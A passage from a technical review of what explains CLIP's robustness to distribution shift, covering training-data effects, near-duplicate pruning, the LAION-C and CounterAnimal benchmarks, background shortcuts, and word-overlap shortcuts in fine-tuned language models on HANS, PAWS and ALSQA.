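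Interpolating between the 40% and 60% rows of the first table gives an estimate for a classifier trained on ImageNet. At 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, it would average about 14% on the four changed sets, or 12% if the average also included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Switching from ImageNet to YFCC images therefore raises the average by roughly five to seven points at equal ImageNet accuracy, while CLIP's captions add almost nothing. The estimate is approximate because the networks differ in design, but Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their full set of models.

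Data size doesn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Taori's group and a later one led by John Miller had trained models on random samples of a dataset. Training on less data lowered the models' accuracy but left their effective robustness unchanged. The label-trained models in the table show the same pattern. Training on ten times as many images raised their accuracy on sketches from 1.0% to 10.8%, but their accuracy on ImageNet rose along with it.

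The wording of the test sentences can change CLIP's shape bias by 23 points. To test whether it also affects robustness, Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred trials, varying the class names, the number of sentences per class and the words around the names, which were random in some trials. Some versions increased ρ, but only by making the model worse. Mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers has the same effect on ρ, because a classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on the original and the changed images.

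To test the role of the loss, the researchers measured several networks trained on ImageNet pictures with other contrastive methods and found little or no effective robustness. A network trained to fill in hidden parts of images did somewhat better, for unknown reasons, but still far worse than CLIP.

The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data. This conclusion is convincing but broad, because "training distribution" covers every difference between two collections of images. YFCC and ImageNet differ in subjects, composition, photographers and how people selected the pictures, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matter.

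Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, accept that the data matters but argue that model size, architecture, image resolution and the choice of classes can also have substantial effects. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because they mainly use average accuracy on the changed test sets, which counts a model that is better at everything as more robust. On a task with 100 classes, they found that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million, which supports the view that the quantity of data isn't essential. However, the ordinary ResNet-50's training images came from sources filtered for those 100 classes, with about 24,000 images per class, while CLIP had to learn from a much wider range of web images.

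### What diversity means

Fang and colleagues credit CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training set. If diversity means more sources, combining sources should improve robustness. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with six collections of captioned images: photographs from Flickr, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, images from Wikipedia, and two broader web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on 5 to 15 million images from each collection.

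No pretraining source was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit did best on ObjectNet. On renditions, models trained on Shutterstock or either of the two web collections did much better than the rest. All six sources gave about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Mixing data sources diluted their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million LAION images had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Training on all 30 million images did not change the mixture's effective robustness. As the researchers varied the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. A mixture was therefore more robust than the worse source, but for any particular change in the images, training on only the best source would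 have worked better.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a straight boundary separates two classes. Let a_k be the accuracy on test set k. In a large dataset with many features,

Φ⁻¹(a_k) = c_k · s_k · q

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale of accuracies so that the curve becomes a straight line. The factor c_k measures how well the direction that separates the classes in the training data matches the direction that separates them in the test set, and s_k measures how cleanly the test classes separate. Everything about the amount of training data, its noise and the algorithm goes into q. Dividing the equation for the changed images by the one for the standard images gives

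Φ⁻¹(a_2) / Φ⁻¹(a_1) = (c_2 · s_2) / (c_1 · s_1)

and q cancels. Suppose this ratio is 0.5. A model with 84% on the standard test then gets 69% on the changed images. If more data doubles q, the two scores rise to 98% and 84%, but the ratio stays at 0.5. Mixing two sources averages their directions, so the ratio ends up between those of the two sources.

The theory matches the experiments, but its conclusion follows partly from its assumption that more data only reduces random error around a fixed direction. In a deep network, more data could also change which features the network learns, which the theory can't represent. The experiments are also small, using at most 30 million images, though Nguyen and colleagues point out that small CLIP models have so far fallen on the same line as OpenAI's.

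Discarding data can help when sources differ in quality. The makers of LAION used an existing CLIP model to measure how similar each image was to its caption, and discarded every image that scored below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that filtering with a more robust model improves robustness, but only up to that model's level. They leave open whether LAION meets the conditions of the proof.

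CLIP's robustness therefore doesn't come from having more data sources. Shutterstock's advantage on sketches suggests that a training set helps when it covers the test conditions, such as drawings or odd camera angles.

### Whether CLIP has already seen the test

CLIP may be robust only because it was trained on web pictures like those in the tests. Researchers chose sketches to test models trained on photographs, but CLIP's training data includes plenty of sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates but only 35% of those without any similar image in LAION. This correlation doesn't prove that CLIP needs close matches, because ordinary-looking sketches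 are probably more common on the web and also easier to recognise.

They therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million LAION images, with near-duplicates already deleted, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images and left the sketches no closer to the new training set than to ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. The retrained model is the one from the earlier example, with an effective robustness of 31 points. Effective robustness was about 36 points before the pruning, so the close matches accounted for only about 5 points.

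Pruning for six test sets together removed 12.4 million images and gave similar results. Accuracy fell to 44.12% on sketches and from 72.9% to 67.88% on ImageNet-R. It changed by at most 1.2 points on the other four sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images isn't the main reason for CLIP's performance.

But this method can leave much of a style in the training data because it deletes only pictures similar to those in the test. If the test has a sketch of a dog, it deletes similar sketches of dogs but may leave thousands of sketches of cats and chairs. Several of the same researchers studied this problem in Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. The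 set pruned for all six tests still contained more than 11 million renditions, at least 6.4% of its images.

They then built LAION-Natural, a training set of about 57 million images that the classifier had labeled as natural with the highest confidence. They compared it with three other sets of the same size. Two had some of the natural images replaced with renditions, and the third was a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy on test sets after they removed images of the wrong style.

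| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP is trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images hardly changes. Training on more natural images didn't close the gap. On most rendition tests, at every training size from 4 to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images was only about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

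These results overturn the pruning experiment's main conclusion for sketches and paintings, but not for photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION. So drawings in the training data can't explain why CLIP's accuracy falls only 6 points on ImageNetV2. LAION-Natural may still include many photographs with the angles and settings found in ObjectNet, but nobody has removed these and retrained the model, perhaps because an unusual angle is harder to define than a drawing.

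The drop on renditions is also what one would expect if CLIP relies on texture unless its training data discourages it. The researchers labelled an image natural if it preserved fine texture and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Texture is nearly always available in a training set of photographs, so a model can rely on it without penalty, but that strategy fails on renditions. However, drawings also differ from photographs in colour and outline, and the researchers didn't test which cues the models used.

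Additional experiments were more favorable to mixing. Models that began with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over. Once a training set has some of each style, adding more of either brings smaller and smaller gains. At a fixed total size, an even split was therefore among the best choices for average accuracy over both styles. This is compatible with the dilution that Nguyen and colleagues found, because a mixture that is second best on each test can still be the best choice for a model that will be used on all of them.

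### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

Images unlike anything on the web offer another test of the rival explanation. The older benchmark ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and compression errors, which are now common in web-scale training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with six artificial distortions. They rebuild a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, cover it with stickers cut from other images, redraw it in short vertical lines, scatter geometric shapes over it, shift parts of it sideways, or give it a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion comes in five strengths.

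They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on a simplified task with 16 broad categories. The table shows some of their results, averaged over all distortions and strengths. For transformers, the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the squares the image is divided into.

| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 85.5% | 47.1% |
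| ViT-B/32, pretrained as CLIP on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained as CLIP on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained as CLIP by OpenAI | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| EVA-G, pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| Average person | – | 47.0% |
| Best person | – | 55.2% |

Pretraining on web data was not enough to make a model hold up under changed images. The ViT-B pretrained on LAION did worse on them than one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, although the two were equally accurate on ImageNet. But the LAION model cuts images into squares twice as wide as the other model does, which may hurt it when a distortion breaks up fine detail.

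Larger models did much better on LAION-C. From ViT-B to ViT-H, both pretrained as CLIP on LAION, accuracy rose by 21 points on LAION-C and by 3 on ImageNet. Of two convolutional networks pretrained the same way, the smaller scored 42.3% and the much larger one 54.8%. Neither comparison fully isolates model size, since the transformers also differ in patch width and the convolutional networks in fine-tuning. Still, these results are some evidence that size helps with distortions that training didn't cover, and by more than the small gain on ImageNet would suggest.

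All the CLIP models in this table were fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores don't directly describe CLIP as OpenAI released it. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during such fine-tuning. The comparison may therefore understate the benefit of web data.

The best models outperform people in the sticker test, where stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. EVA-G averaged 53.4%, while the best person scored 35.7%. At high strengths almost none of the object is visible, so Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognise it from the bits of background that still show. If so, a shortcut makes them more accurate under an unfamiliar distortion.

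### What accuracy under change leaves out

Effective robustness has the same limitation, because it measures how often a model is right on changed images, not which cues the model uses. A higher score on ObjectNet, for instance, doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on backgrounds.

ρ also compares a model only with the ImageNet models behind the baseline. If CLIP and those models all lose 10 points when an animal appears in an unusual place, ρ is zero, although every one of them relies on the background. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, provide some evidence of this. They compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on images labelled for ten visual factors, again allowing for each model's overall accuracy. CLIP did better on six factors, including texture and shape, and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects.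 On backgrounds, it followed the same trend as the other models.

The comparison also confirms that data size matters little by this kind of measure. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trends, while models trained on OpenAI's private dataset followed different ones. The LAION models did better on shape, and the OpenAI models did better on background and pose.

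Another problem is that the baseline models were trained on ImageNet, which gives them an advantage on the standard test that CLIP doesn't have. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest how large this advantage can be. When they added about 1.1 million ImageNet training images to their 200 million from LAION, accuracy rose from 62.12% to 68.66% on ImageNet but slipped from 44.80% to 43.99% on ObjectNet. The drop between the two tests grew from 17 to 25 points, and ρ would fall too, even though the model was hardly any worse on ObjectNet. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore reflect the baseline models' advantage on ImageNet.

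The usual tests also target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP may have learned different shortcuts from captioned web images. Finding those requires a test such as CounterAnimal, which includes photos of animals against backgrounds that CLIP doesn't associate with them.

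## Background shortcuts that CLIP learns from its own training data

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to test whether CLIP relies on the backgrounds against which animals usually appear, a kind of shortcut that ImageNet-based tests may miss.

They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. After discarding unclear and mislabelled pictures, they labelled each background as snow, grass, water or one of eleven other types. They had one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, classify the photographs by choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. They kept an animal if this model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's easy group, and those with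 the lowest-accuracy background became its hard group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass, and 87.76% of vultures in the sky but 41.84% in trees.

If CLIP learned these backgrounds as shortcuts, the easy ones should be more common on the web. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds among the top 100 results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears, for example, appeared 17 times on snow and once on grass. But arctic foxes appeared slightly more often on grass, their hard background, than on snow. Many of the counts are also very small.

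### Larger models, more data and better filtering

The table shows accuracy in per cent for CLIP models ranging in size from B through L, H and G to bigG. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web datasets filtered more strictly than LAION.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
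| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Larger models had smaller drops. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, whose image network has about 20 times as many parameters. The amount of training probably explains little of this difference, because ViT-bigG/14 processed about 39 billion images, counting repeats, and the other four models processed 32 to 34 billion.

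But the larger models also made fewer errors on the easy photographs. ViT-B/16's error rate rose from 26.8% on easy photographs to 46.8% on hard ones, a factor of 1.7. ViT-bigG/14's rose from 12.4% to 23.0%, a factor of 1.9. Greater size therefore reduced the extra errors on hard photographs by only about the same proportion as errors in general. Wang and colleagues report that larger models keep their advantage under effective robustness, which adjusts differently for accuracy on the easy photographs. Whether size helps specifically with backgrounds thus depends on how one adjusts for general accuracy. Some adjustment is necessary, because a CLIP model trained on just 1.4 million images recognised almost none of the animals in either group, and so its accuracy dropped by only 0.01 points.

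More data made less difference. LAION-2B has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, but training on it lowered the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger sample of the web contains the same correlations. Their appendix reports a larger difference for ViT-B/16, whose drop was 21.7 points with a 140-million-image subset of DataComp-1B and 16.1 with the full dataset. However, the model trained on the full dataset also processed about ten times as many images in total, so longer training could explain the improvement.

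Filtering the training data reduced the accuracy drop more. Replacing LAION-2B with DataComp-1B cut the drop for ViT-L/14 from 16.0 to 9.4 points, even though DataComp-1B is smaller. With DataComp-1B, the error rate still nearly doubled between the two groups, from 10.7% to 20.1%, so again the model had mostly become better at recognising animals in general.

### The comparison with ImageNet models

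Models trained on ImageNet seem to do better on CounterAnimal than CLIP. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet lost 15.4 points on the hard photographs, while OpenAI's CLIP version of the same network lost 23.3. The first version of *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024) presented this as surprising evidence that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP.

This comparison is unfair because of how the groups were chosen. Photographs that are difficult for a CLIP model for any reason are likely to end up in the hard group, while those that are difficult only for ImageNet models can end up in either group. The selection also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts per class instead of using one, the drop for the model used to choose the groups shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

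In the revised version, Wang and colleagues state that they deliberately biased the construction towards CLIP. They also include a control called CounterAnimal-I, for which they repeated the procedure but used an ImageNet ResNet-50 to choose the easy and hard groups. The table compares the drops in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Groups chosen by CLIP | Groups chosen by ImageNet model |
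|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | OpenAI's data | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| ViT-G/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |

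When the ImageNet model was used to choose the backgrounds, CLIP had the smaller drop in every comparison between models of the same architecture except the one with the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP has weaknesses of its own, but not that it relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. The revised abstract is closer to this conclusion. It drops the general claim about robustness and says that the shortcuts in CounterAnimal have limited influence on ImageNet models, though a 15.4-point drop is still large.

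The control also weakens the result about model size. With the control, the drop shrank by 4.2 points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, compared with 9.4 points originally, and ViT-G/14 did hardly better than the smallest model. Moving ViT-B/16 from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by 4.0 points, almost as much as the whole increase in size did. Part of the original trend may have appeared because the largest models have less in common with the small CLIP model used to choose the photographs. But the control selects for weaknesses of an ImageNet model, so it could miss an effect of size on the shortcuts that CLIP learns from the web.

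### How much of the drop comes from the background

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses CounterAnimal, treats the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its answers partly on the background. But the hard photographs could also be harder for other reasons. For example, branches may partly hide a vulture in a tree, while one in the sky has a clear outline.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the animals with a separate model and placing them on plain grey. The drop for a CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. They conclude that the background is a factor but perhaps not the main one. This estimate depends on how cleanly the animals are cut out, which may be harder to do when the background is cluttered.

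In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attribute even less of the drop to backgrounds. They grouped similar parts of each image, blocked CLIP's access to one group at a time, and measured how much the match between image and label weakened. They counted an error as caused by the background if the most influential parts lay mainly there. By this measure, backgrounds caused 6.23% of a ViT-B/16's errors on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones. In most errors, the model confused similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

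This method probably misses some of the background's influence. If CLIP uses the animal itself to narrow the answer to two similar animals, a little grass or snow could still affect which one it picks. The error would then count as a confusion between similar classes. Removing the background measures its influence more directly, so Rubinstein and colleagues' estimate is more convincing.

Agarwal and colleagues also used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. The ViT-B/16's accuracy averaged 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds can therefore greatly affect CLIP's accuracy, though the editor may also have altered the objects.

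### Why learning from captions doesn't prevent it

CLIP's contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps match an image to its caption. If captions of polar bears often mention snow, detecting snow helps find the right caption. If snow and polar bears nearly always occur together, CLIP also learns to place the words "polar bear" close to snowy images. The label "a photo of a polar bear" then matches a snowy photograph better than a grassy one, even though the label doesn't mention snow.

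Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model with two classes. Each image and its caption come from the same two hidden signals, one for the animal and one for the background. The animal signal has an average strength of 1 and a spread of σ, and the background signal has a strength of m and a smaller spread of s. The background matches the animal in a share p of the training pairs, where p is close to 1. With a large training set and a strong enough background signal, the error rate on images with the wrong background is at least about

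1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2mp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2mp − 1)²s²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ = 1, s = 0.5, m = 2 and p is almost 1. Then κ is about −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least 66% of these images, which is worse than guessing.

The proof shows that contrastive training can produce the shortcut, but it covers only a linear model with two signals, so it doesn't show how strong the shortcut is in a real CLIP model. Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures of objects in which each class had its own background colour 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the background colour. Neither kind made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary training with labels, even though naming the background could have helped the network tell it apart from the object. This fits Fang et al.'s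 finding that the contrastive loss doesn't explain CLIP's effective robustness.

### CLIP's internal components and Waterbirds

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence on model size that doesn't depend on CounterAnimal. The researchers split CLIP's final description of an image into components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They estimated each component's contribution to the match with a class name by multiplying its activity by the match's sensitivity to that activity. They then looked for images outside the class that CLIP confidently matched to it because some component contributed far more than usual. This uncovered over 220 failures, which involved ambiguous words like "crane", compound names like "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious visual cues.

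The researchers used these images, together with 50 known spurious cues from ImageNet, to test four sizes of CLIP from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. They measured how reliably each model scored true images of a class above the misleading ones. Larger models did consistently better, but they were also better at telling true images from images of unrelated classes. As with CounterAnimal, the improvement may therefore come mostly from better recognition overall. Even the larger models scored some misleading images above true ones.

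A classifier trained on top of CLIP can also learn a new shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on top of a medical version of CLIP, and it learned to treat a red tint as a sign of harmless skin. Adding red to the images reduced its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. In their tests on ImageNet classes, spurious cues affected classification with text labels less than they affected classifiers trained on the same image descriptions.

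Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which makes the conflict between bird and background clearer. CLIP chooses between text labels without training on the dataset, so any reliance on the background comes from pretraining. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. A modified version called CLIPpy was less sensitive to the background despite training on 12 million images instead of 400 million. This shows that huge datasets aren't the only way to reduce the problem, but not that less data helps, since CLIPpy also has a different design.

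Rubinstein and colleagues report accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background for two CLIP models. The ResNet-50 scored 72.9%, and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 83.6%. Removing the background raised these scores to 92.5% and 96.0%. The background reduced the smaller model's accuracy more, but removing it eliminated roughly three-quarters of the errors in both models. The method used the correct label to choose which object to keep, so these gains are somewhat overstated.

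Wang and colleagues also tested two vision-language models with CLIP-style image networks, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. With 20 possible answers per photograph, LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.06% on easy photographs and 30.09% on hard ones. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 86.38% and 72.12%. LLaVA-1.5 made so many mistakes on the easy photographs that its smaller drop is weak evidence of how much it relies on backgrounds. Both vision-language models date from 2023, so their results are a poor guide to current systems.

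*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into a stricter test, using its photographs for tasks such as telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. In training, each species appears against only one background, and most of the test photographs swap the backgrounds. The test can therefore show whether a classifier relies more on the animal or the background when both fit the training data perfectly.

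## Word overlap in larger fine-tuned language models

The tests of CLIP did not settle whether increasing a model's size makes it rely less on backgrounds or just makes it better at recognising animals. This question is easier to study in text, because researchers can reorder a few words so that a shortcut fails while the vocabulary stays the same.

Most of this work uses natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set, MNLI, contains about 393,000 crowdsourced pairs. When every word of a hypothesis also appears in the premise, the MNLI label is usually entailment, so a model can do well on such pairs by comparing words and ignoring their order.

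The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it has the same words as the first. A model that only checks for word overlap labels both pairs "entailment".

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used pairs like these to build a conflict test called HANS. They generated its 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates, and entailment is the correct answer for half the pairs. A third of the pairs test word overlap in any order. Another third test whether a model accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, as when it concludes from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. The rest test whether it accepts any whole clause in the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the artist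 slept.

The base version of BERT scored 84% on MNLI after being fine-tuned on it. On the word-overlap pairs in HANS, the model scored 95% where the shortcut gives the right answer and 16% where it doesn't. It failed on all of the simplest reversals, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators".

People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but unlike the models, crowdworkers did about equally well on pairs with entailment (75%) and pairs without it (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

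BERT could probably tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. Its failure therefore resembles that of the Waterbirds networks, which could recognise a bird but relied on the background. MNLI did little to train BERT to use this ability. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, only the premise has a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a model can handle them with a second shortcut about negation.

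Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%. BERT did less well when the researchers left some templates out of the added pairs. When they left out passive premises that imply the hypothesis, BERT got every example of that kind wrong, probably because the added pairs had taught it a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

### Base and large models on three tasks

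Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested whether larger models rely less on word overlap. They measured reliance with the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails

A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100. McCoy's BERT, with 95% and 16%, scores 79.

The researchers compared base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from 2018 to 2020. The base models have about 110 million parameters and the large ones about 350 million. They fine-tuned each model six times and took the median result after one pass through the training data and again after six passes.

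For natural language inference, they trained on MNLI and tested on the word-overlap part of HANS. For paraphrase detection, they trained on question pairs from Quora and tested on PAWS, 677 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The last task was deciding whether a passage answers a question. No suitable conflict test existed for it, so they had crowdworkers rewrite questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, using more words from the passage. The result, ALSQA, has 365 questions, about half of which the passage doesn't answer.

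The table shows results in per cent, with the base model before the arrow and the large model after it.

| Test and model | Passes | Standard accuracy | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT | 1 | 83.8 → 84.9 | 97.3 → 91.1 | 3.6 → 27.6 | 93.7 → 63.5 |
| HANS, BERT | 6 | 84.5 → 85.8 | 62.0 → 82.6 | 43.5 → 68.0 | 18.5 → 14.6 |
| HANS, RoBERTa | 1 | 85.9 → 87.8 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 9.7 → 81.4 | 89.7 → 18.4 |
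| HANS, RoBERTa | 6 | 87.1 → 89.3 | 98.0 → 99.6 | 76.8 → 92.4 | 21.2 → 4.2 |
| PAWS, RoBERTa | 1 | 89.4 → 89.1 | 93.7 → 95.0 | 9.3 → 19.0 | 84.4 → 76.0 |
| PAWS, RoBERTa | 6 | 91.6 → 91.9 | 90.1 → 94.8 | 21.9 → 23.9 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
| PAWS, ELECTRA | 1 | 90.0 → 90.8 | 89.3 → 98.4 | 17.5 → 23.9 | 71.8 → 74.5 |
| PAWS, ELECTRA | 6 | 91.8 → 92.5 | 89.5 → 93.7 | 35.1 → 42.0 | 54.4 → 51.7 |
| ALSQA, ELECTRA | 1 | 83.5 → 90.3 | 90.8 → 89.5 | 53.7 → 71.4 | 37.1 → 18.1 |
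| ALSQA, ELECTRA | 6 | 83.5 → 91.0 | 90.5 → 91.1 | 54.6 → 72.3 | 35.9 → 18.8 |

Size made the largest difference in RoBERTa after one pass. The HEUR score was 89.7 for the base model and 18.4 for the large one, while the large model's standard accuracy was only about two points higher. After six passes, the base model's score had fallen to 21.2. The paper gives the large model's final score as 4.2, which seems to be an error because the two accuracies beside it differ by 7.2, but either figure is lower than the base model's.

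BERT's HEUR scores after six passes are misleading. A model that answered "entailment" to a random 60% of the pairs would score 60% where the shortcut works and 40% where it fails, for a HEUR of 20. The base BERT's 62.0% and 43.5% are close to that. Longer training had made it answer "entailment" less often, but it still could hardly tell the two kinds of pair apart. Averaged over both kinds, it got about 53% right and the large BERT about 75%, although their HEUR scores were close, at 18.5 and 14.6. Bandel and colleagues also tested three smaller BERTs, with 4 to 41 million parameters. After six passes their HEUR scores ranged from 28.4 to 94.9, but all three averaged about 50% on the pairs, so only the large BERT did clearly better than guessing among the five models.

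On PAWS, the larger model twice had a worse (higher) HEUR score. From the smaller model to the larger, the score rose from 68.2 to 70.9 for RoBERTa after six passes, and from 71.8 to 74.5 for ELECTRA after one. Both large models were more accurate where the shortcut fails, but their HEUR rose because they improved even more where it works. These exceptions therefore don't show that larger models make more shortcut errors. Still, size helped little on PAWS, and even the best model labelled most non-paraphrases as paraphrases.

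HANS is the only one of the three tests where size reduced shortcut errors by much more than ordinary errors. After one pass, the large RoBERTa made 13% fewer errors than the base model on the standard MNLI test and 79% fewer on the HANS pairs where overlap fails, a difference that general improvement can't explain. On ALSQA, the large ELECTRA made 41% fewer errors on the standard test and 38% fewer where overlap fails. On PAWS, after six passes, the corresponding reductions were 4% and 3% for RoBERTa, and 9% and 11% for ELECTRA.

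Longer training had a similar effect to increasing model size on HANS and PAWS but made almost no difference on ALSQA. Bandel and colleagues suspect that ELECTRA had already stopped using the shortcut there during the first pass through the training data. Halfway through that pass, the large model's HEUR was several points higher than at the end of training.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

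The overlap shortcut is equally available to small and large models in the training data. The best explanation for their different behaviour is that large models learn more from the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut. Much of the evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020).

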